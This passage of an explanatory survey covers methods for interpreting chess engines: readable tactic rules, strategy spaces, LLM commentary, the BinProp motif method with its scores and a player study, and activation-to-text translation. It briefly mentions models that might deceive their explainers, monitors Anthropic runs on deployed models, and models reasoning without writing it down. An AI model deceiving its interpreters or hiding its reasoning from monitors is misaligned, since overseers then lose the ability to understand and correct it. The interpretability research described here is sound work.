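For both tasks, the researchers knew a short, correct answer before training began. The simulated particles obeyed a formula the researchers had written, and the rule for remainders fits in a sentence. A network that learned the task well had to compute something close to that answer, so the researchers could recognise it when they found it. Even then, the network may use an unexpected method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that networks with slightly different designs can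 learn another procedure for the same sums.

Chess also has a short exact solution, which is to search every line to the end of the game, but neither AlphaZero nor a person can carry it out. The network has learned an approximation, and there may be no short formula for that approximation. A short formula can still be useful without being the exact law behind the data. Cranmer and colleagues applied their method to simulations of dark matter as well, where they did not know the formula in advance, and found a new one that worked better than the network on unfamiliar data. In chess, the best candidates for such formulas are probably narrow judgements, such as when a trapped bishop is worth less than a pawn, because whole evaluations depend on too many things at once.

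The physics method also depended on a network whose structure matched the problem. Forces between pairs of particles add up, so the researchers could look for a formula for a single pair. The effects of chess pieces don't add up pair by pair. A rook and a queen on the same file may be dangerous only if a third piece has left it, and a formula for pairs would not account for that third piece.

### Tactics and strategies in readable form

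Some researchers start with rules that chess players can already read and check how well those rules describe good play. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) uses seven patterns that a program learned from labelled examples in 1992. The patterns include forks, pins and skewers, and each is a logical rule that suggests moves. The fork rule suggests a move that attacks the king and another piece at once.

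The rules were tested on 325,830 positions from online games. Coverage is the share of positions where a rule suggests a move. Divergence is how much worse the suggested moves are than an engine's best moves, in hundredths of a pawn.

| Rule | Coverage | Divergence from Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Random move | 100% | 328 |
| Discovered check | about 0% | 339 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 |
| Threat | 96% | 379 |
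| Pin | 79% | 526 |
| Check | 45% | 549 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 |

By this measure, all seven rules are worse than choosing at random. A rule that recommends every available fork will often recommend one that loses a piece. But the measure may exaggerate how bad the rules are, because it adds up the errors of as many as three suggestions, with weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, and doesn't divide by the total weight. Three suggestions that are each two pawns worse than the best move give a total of 426, while one gives 200. If the random player suggested only one move, as its description implies, the comparison favours the random player. The rules also apply to different sets of positions, and a mistake may do more damage where a fork is possible.

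When Krishnan and Martens used Maia's beginner version as the standard instead of Stockfish, five of the seven rules did better than random moves. They concluded that the rules resemble a beginner's play. They did not fit the rules to a neural network, and they planned to test them on people but had not done so. Like AlphaZero's advance of the rook's pawn, the rules are of little use without knowing when to apply them.

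Strategies are harder to define because they develop over many moves. Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, represent a position as a point with seven coordinates: material, mobility, vulnerability, control of the centre, coordination, pressure and space. A game traces one path through this space for each player. The researchers marked out regions for three strategies: attacking the king, sacrificing material for positional advantages and dominating space. Their program recognises a strategy when a player's path stays in its region for several moves and heads towards the region's centre.

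Banaee and Lowry illustrate this with two games by world champions. In Mikhail Tal's 1962 game against Hecht, White's path enters the region for a king attack after move 15 and stays there for three moves. In Tigran Petrosian's 1961 game against Pachman, White's path spends two moves after move 13 in the region for a positional sacrifice. Both results agree with expert commentary. They did not measure how often the program fails to detect a strategy or detects one that isn't there.

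Banaee and Lowry set the boundaries of the regions by hand, and their paper defines a king attack inconsistently. One passage requires low vulnerability, because the attacker's own king should be safe, while another requires high vulnerability. Seven coordinates are few enough for a player to remember, but the researchers did not fit them to AlphaZero or any other network, so it is unknown how much of a strong engine's play the coordinates could predict.

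## Explaining engine moves in words with language models

A player who asks why an engine prefers a move usually wants a short answer like one a coach would give. Language models can write such answers about any position without anyone examining the engine's network or reducing it to rules, but it is hard to know whether the answers are right.

### Comments that are false or beside the point

A language model learns which words tend to go together, and chess writing often mentions pins, weak squares and open files. The model may therefore describe a pin in a position that has none. A computer can catch many such errors by checking the comment against the board.

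A comment that is true but irrelevant to why the move is good is harder to catch than a false one. Suppose someone compares four positions where White stands better with four where White doesn't, and looks for a fact that holds in all of the first four and none of the others. There are 736 possible facts of the form "a white knight stands on e5". If each had an even chance of being true on any board, independently of the other boards, it would have a 1 in 256 chance of fitting all eight. About three would then fit by luck, and a fluent writer could turn any of them into a convincing sentence.

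*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a similar mistake in brain research. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance matches, it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues say that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives.

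### Commentators with an engine behind them

Early systems tried to make comments more accurate by giving the text generator access to a chess engine. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019) describes a generator trained together with a neural engine so that it could use the engine's representation of the board and predicted moves. It could describe a move, judge its quality, compare it with other moves, explain the plan behind it or sum up the game. It did better than earlier systems on all five kinds of comment.

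*Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) uses nearly the same five kinds of comment and steers a language model with tags from Leela. An engine can easily check a comment that a move leaves a rook hanging. A comment about a plan, such as "Trying to force a queen's trade and prevent Bb5", is harder to check because it concerns moves that neither player has made.

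Concept-guided Chess Commentary (CCC), the system in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), also uses the network's internal activations. Its developers used Stockfish 8 to find positions where a concept is present or absent, then trained a linear probe to detect the concept from Leela's activations. For a new move, CCC selects the concepts it scores as most important and gives them to a language model, which writes the comment. The probes show that the concepts can be read from Leela's activations, but not that Leela chose the move because of them.

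*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes two recent ways to score commentary. Cui, Ling and Ng had a language model turn an engine's lines into a written plan. People and other language models then followed the plan in chess puzzles, and Stockfish evaluated the positions they reached. ACT-Eval, by Hebbar and colleagues, splits a comment into individual claims, checks the factual ones with chess software and measures how many of an expert's points the comment covers. The factual check doesn't test relevance, so it would pass a true remark about an irrelevant pawn.

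### Where the advantage is kept and where it is lost

Press and Golubev of Nebius AI designed a test to catch such remarks. They ask what becomes true after the engine's move but not after a weaker one. The answer has to be a motif, a property that a position either has or lacks. The language model writes each motif as a short computer program, so they can test it on any board.

The researchers took 100 positions from master games in which exactly one move keeps an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns, which is a 57% to 61% chance of winning by a formula that Lichess uses. The alternative move is at least 0.75 pawns worse. Stockfish then played on from both moves, branching into several plausible lines, and they collected quiet positions from these lines, with no check or obvious capture.

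These positions fall into three groups. Positives come after the best move and keep the advantage, while negatives come after the weaker move. Nearby negatives also come after the best move, but a few turns later the same player makes a weaker move and loses the advantage. Nearby negatives look much like positives because they share most of the same moves.

The language model sees four positives and four negatives, and no nearby negatives. The researchers then test its motif on eight new positions from each group. If $a_{\text{pos}}$, $a_{\text{neg}}$ and $a_{\text{near}}$ are the shares it gets right, its score is

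$$\min(a_{\text{pos}},\,a_{\text{neg}},\,a_{\text{near}})$$

In one position, the best move is a pawn capture on d4 and the second-best is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true of the positives and false of the negatives, so it fits everything the model was given. But Black also has a pawn on d6 in the nearby negative that Press and Golubev show, where the advantage is gone. A reader can tell from the pawn which move the player chose at the start, but little about who stands better. A motif that classified every positive and negative correctly and every nearby negative incorrectly would be right on two-thirds of the boards and score zero.

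A better motif, from Anthropic's model Opus 5, is true when White has pushed a pawn past the middle of the board and Black has no minor piece (bishop or knight) in White's half. It scored 87.5%, so it was right on at least seven of the eight positions in every group. It makes sense to a player because White has gained space and Black's minor pieces aren't on active squares. But all 24 boards come from the same starting position, so the score shows that the motif holds up across different continuations, but not that it would be a good guide in another game.

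### Building a stock of motifs

BinProp, Press and Golubev's own method, looks for motifs that matter in chess generally before it tries to explain any particular move. It uses 100,000 positions where the player to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns, and 100,000 where that player is behind by as much. A language model proposes a motif $f$, and a computer measures how much more often it occurs in the winning positions:

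$$\Delta(f)=\Pr(f\mid\text{winning})-\Pr(f\mid\text{losing})$$

Being ahead in material, for example, occurs in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, so its $\Delta$ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif only if its $\Delta$ is above one point. It also rejects a new motif if more than 70% of the winning positions that have it also have a motif already in the collection. The exception is when the new motif has the higher $\Delta$, in which case it can replace the old one.

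After each proposal, the model receives the result and tries again, for 100 rounds. One proposal, a tactical shot that wins back material, appeared in 4.3% of winning positions but 6.1% of losing ones. BinProp rejected it and returned three losing positions that contained the tactic, along with the lines of code that had produced the wrong answer.

To explain a move, BinProp checks its collection against the four positives and four negatives. A motif's fit is the share of positives where it is true or the share of negatives where it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp then ranks the motifs by

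$$\Delta(f)\times\text{fit}(f)$$

and picks the top three. Suppose a material motif with a $\Delta$ of 0.56 has a fit of only 50%, while a motif about king safety has a $\Delta$ of 0.12 and a perfect fit. The formula gives 0.28 to the first and 0.12 to the second, so it prefers the motif that says less about this move. (The fits are invented.) In Press and Golubev's own comparison of four models, the formula did no better than a random choice among motifs with a fit of at least 50%. The check on fit matters much more. When they ranked by $\Delta$ alone and dropped this check, the score of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 fell from about 23% to 1%.

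The benefit of the feedback is also uncertain. In shorter runs of about 32 proposals, three of the four best models did better when they proposed every motif without seeing earlier results. Each condition had only one run, so the differences may be due to chance.

BinProp writes its explanations last, using facts from the motif's program. In a 2022 game between Carlsen and Arjun Erigaisi, one motif was true because White's bishop on d3 attacked g6 and h7 and the queen on a3 attacked f8, all near Black's king. Black had no defender on g6 and no similar attack, and material was equal. A script puts these facts into stock sentences, a language model rewrites the sentences to make them readable, and another script checks claims such as where the pieces stand. This process limits the model's ability to add false details, such as a pin that isn't on the board.

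### What the scores mean

The table compares BinProp with direct prompting, in which the model sees the eight boards and writes up to three motifs for them at once.

| Model | Direct prompting | BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
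| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

All eight models improved, though DeepSeek's gain is within the margin of error. Direct prompting mostly produced motifs based on incidental features of the board. One of Fable 5's motifs checked for a white queen on d1 and a black queen on a5, and one of Opus 5's required only that each side have a queen and a rook. In BinProp, the models write motifs for 200,000 positions at once and have to make them work for both colours, which probably rules out most motifs like these.

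A rule that tossed a coin for every board would be right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of three such results averages 35%, more than any model achieved. Fable 5's 29.6% therefore doesn't mean that it explained 30% of the moves. A coin is still no substitute for a motif, because it would reach 87.5% only about once in 23,000 tries. A real property of the board tends to be right or wrong about a whole group of similar positions together, so it often scores zero. Choosing the best of all eight models' motifs with hindsight raises the average to 66%, which Press and Golubev take as a sign that better selection could help, but the best of 24 coin-tossing rules would average about 60%.

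Some evidence links higher scores to better chess. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66). Some correlation was likely, since the score also depends on telling good continuations from worse ones.

They used Fable 5 to give CCC the same eight boards and turn its comments into programs, and CCC scored 5.1%. CCC's explanation of Anatoly Karpov's knight move to e4 was the centralised knight, while BinProp's combined material balance, king safety and attacking pressure. CCC's developers didn't design it for this test, and converting its comments to code may have lost some of their meaning, even though Fable 5 checked each conversion twice. Cui and colleagues' method scored below 3% under similar conditions, but it is meant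 to give a plan of play, which a list of properties may capture badly.

BinProp also raised every model's score in Go and shogi. In draughts it helped seven models but lowered Fable 5's score from 35.5% to 24.1%.

### What fifteen titled players preferred

Press and Golubev asked fifteen titled players, including three International Masters and nine FIDE Masters, to compare the explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same model, one produced with BinProp and one with direct prompting. The players chose the one that better explained why a side stood better, without knowing the source or score of either. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

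| Questions | Choices | Preferred BinProp | Preferred the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 59.9% (48.5–70.9) | 60.8% (49.8–71.5) |
| At least 75% of players agreed | 133 | 66.9% (49.6–82.8) | 68.4% (51.4–84.0) |
| All players agreed | 71 | 74.6% (48.4–94.7) | 77.5% (52.9–95.2) |

The players leaned towards BinProp, but every interval for that preference includes 50%, so they may have had no preference. The evidence that they preferred higher-scoring explanations is slightly stronger. Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time, which suggests many choices were close or a matter of taste. The study didn't test whether anyone played better after reading an explanation.

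A player might find some of the motifs hard to use, because 19 of Fable 5's 20 combine several ideas. One requires that a player is not behind in material, is not in check, has no piece the opponent can profitably take, and has at least one of six advantages, such as a winning capture, a safe advanced pawn or a strong attack on the king. A reader can hardly tell from this checklist which idea matters. Opus 5 scored almost as well with motifs that mostly involve a single idea, such as a knight with few safe squares.

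Nearly all the motifs that language models propose are familiar, such as passed pawns and bishop pairs, because the models learned chess from what people have written. A few are odder. One from Opus 5 compares the share of each side's legal moves that would risk losing the moved piece, and applies when the gap is at least 12 percentage points. This may be a useful measure of which side is running out of safe moves, but nobody can work it out during a game.

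### The engine's reasons and the player's

BinProp uses only Stockfish's moves and evaluations, not its network. Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well an idea separates favourable positions from unfavourable ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. They applied BinProp to AlphaGo's move 37 and found three properties that held after it but not after the three alternatives KataGo ranked highest. These properties may be good reasons to play the move, but they aren't evidence of why AlphaGo played it.

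This hardly matters to a player. A coach can explain a grandmaster's move without knowing what the grandmaster was thinking, and the student benefits if the advice works in the next game. The continuations are a bigger concern for a player, because Stockfish plays both sides for several moves before the motif appears, and the player has to find those moves alone.

Someone checking an engine needs to know when it will make mistakes, which depends on the real reasons for its moves. KataGo usually identifies which groups of stones are safe, so a motif about safe groups would describe its choices well in almost every game. But the motif would not reveal that KataGo misjudges groups that form a ring. BinProp would be especially bad at finding such faults because it assumes the engine's evaluations are correct. If KataGo wrongly evaluates a group as safe, BinProp looks for properties that make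 the position good.

### A tutor that answers questions

An explanation written in advance can't adapt to a reader who doesn't understand it. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose "agentic interpretability", in which a language model teaches a person about itself over a conversation of many turns. The model takes the initiative, keeps track of what the person knows and uses this to help the person understand it. Been Kim, the first author, also worked on the study that used example puzzles to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

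Their chess example extends that study. A version of AlphaZero built on a language model would first assess a player, finding for instance that they understand sacrifices but struggle with complex positional play. It would then introduce a new concept called "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone, and answer questions. The idea of teaching slightly above a pupil's level comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The tutor is hypothetical, so there are no results from players.

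The strange name is useful because existing words make a new idea sound like an old one. Kim and colleagues point to work by Hewitt and others that adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary for one of the model's own concepts. The word might stand for the model's concept of a good answer, which may differ from people's. People and the model can then use the word in conversation.

Chess players borrowed the German word "zugzwang" for a position where having to move is a disadvantage, and the concept is now easy to discuss. But they understand the word because they have seen examples and can check new positions against them. They would need the same kind of examples to understand an invented term like "super_chess_37". A player and a tutor could both use the term fluently and mean different things by it, so a fair test would be whether the player can pick out new positions where the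 concept applies.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on a cooperative model and may leave out important behaviour, which makes it a poor choice for detecting deception. They suggest that researchers could alter the model's activations during the conversation and check whether its account stays consistent with the changes. Evaluation is also difficult, because the person's replies are part of the method and no two conversations are alike. It is easier in chess, where an engine can score a pupil's moves before and after any lesson, and a second group of pupils can have ordinary lessons for comparison.

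### Translating activations into text

A tutor's account of its own concepts may be wrong even if it is trying to help. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead train a model to put activations into words. A language model called the verbaliser reads an activation $h$ and writes a description. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

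$$\lVert h-\text{AR}(\text{AV}(h))\rVert^2$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. A sparse autoencoder also has to rebuild activations, but from feature strengths that people must then label. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for this roundabout test, which is that nobody knows what an activation really encodes and so nobody can mark a description right or wrong directly.

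Using the descriptions, the reconstructor recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions also seem to capture some of the information a model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse, then converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activations changed the rhyme to fit the mouse about half the time.

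Descriptions can still contain false details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty, for example, might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more reliable if it recurs across neighbouring words. A chess player would need more precision, because "a rook attacks the king" and "a rook almost attacks the king" have the same theme.

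Anthropic now puts more weight on this kind of work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Translation tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

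The team also changed direction because it wants results that help with safety within about six to 18 months. Part of the urgency is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions about where to spend effort don't show that a complete account is impossible, for language models or for chess.

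### A network that has never read a word

AlphaZero's and Leela's activations are harder to put into words than a language model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the verbaliser and the reconstructor from copies of the model they want to explain, which can already write and whose activations already relate to words. Even so, the verbaliser wrote nonsense until they trained it on some summaries of ordinary text. A copy of Leela couldn't write at all, because it takes in a board and outputs moves and evaluations. A separate language model would have to learn what Leela's activations mean.

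A model that translates Leela's activations into words would need training data. *LatentQA*, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations, says the main difficulty is collecting activations paired with descriptions. For Leela, researchers could pair activations with human comments or with labels from Stockfish. The translator would then learn to find king safety and open files, as CCC does, but would have no examples of ideas that people lack.

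Training by reconstruction doesn't require example descriptions, but it has a loophole. Leela's activations depend entirely on the position, which fits on one line of text, so a description could list the pieces and give the reconstructor everything it needs without explaining anything. Researchers could close the loophole by showing the reconstructor the board from the start. The text would then help only if it added something the reconstructor couldn't work out from the board, such as the result of a calculation or a judgement about the pawns. Players would still have to find out whether they could use that information.
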